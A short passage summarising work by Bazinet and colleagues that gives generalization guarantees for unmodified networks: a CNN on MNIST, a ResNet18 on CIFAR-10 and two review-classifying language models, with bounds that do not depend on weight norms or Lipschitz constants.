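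Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and two language models that classified product reviews, without changing their training. The guarantees were much stronger than earlier ones that also apply to unmodified networks. They do not depend on the original network's weight norms or Lipschitz constant, so they can certify that a network predicts well even when its norms are large.
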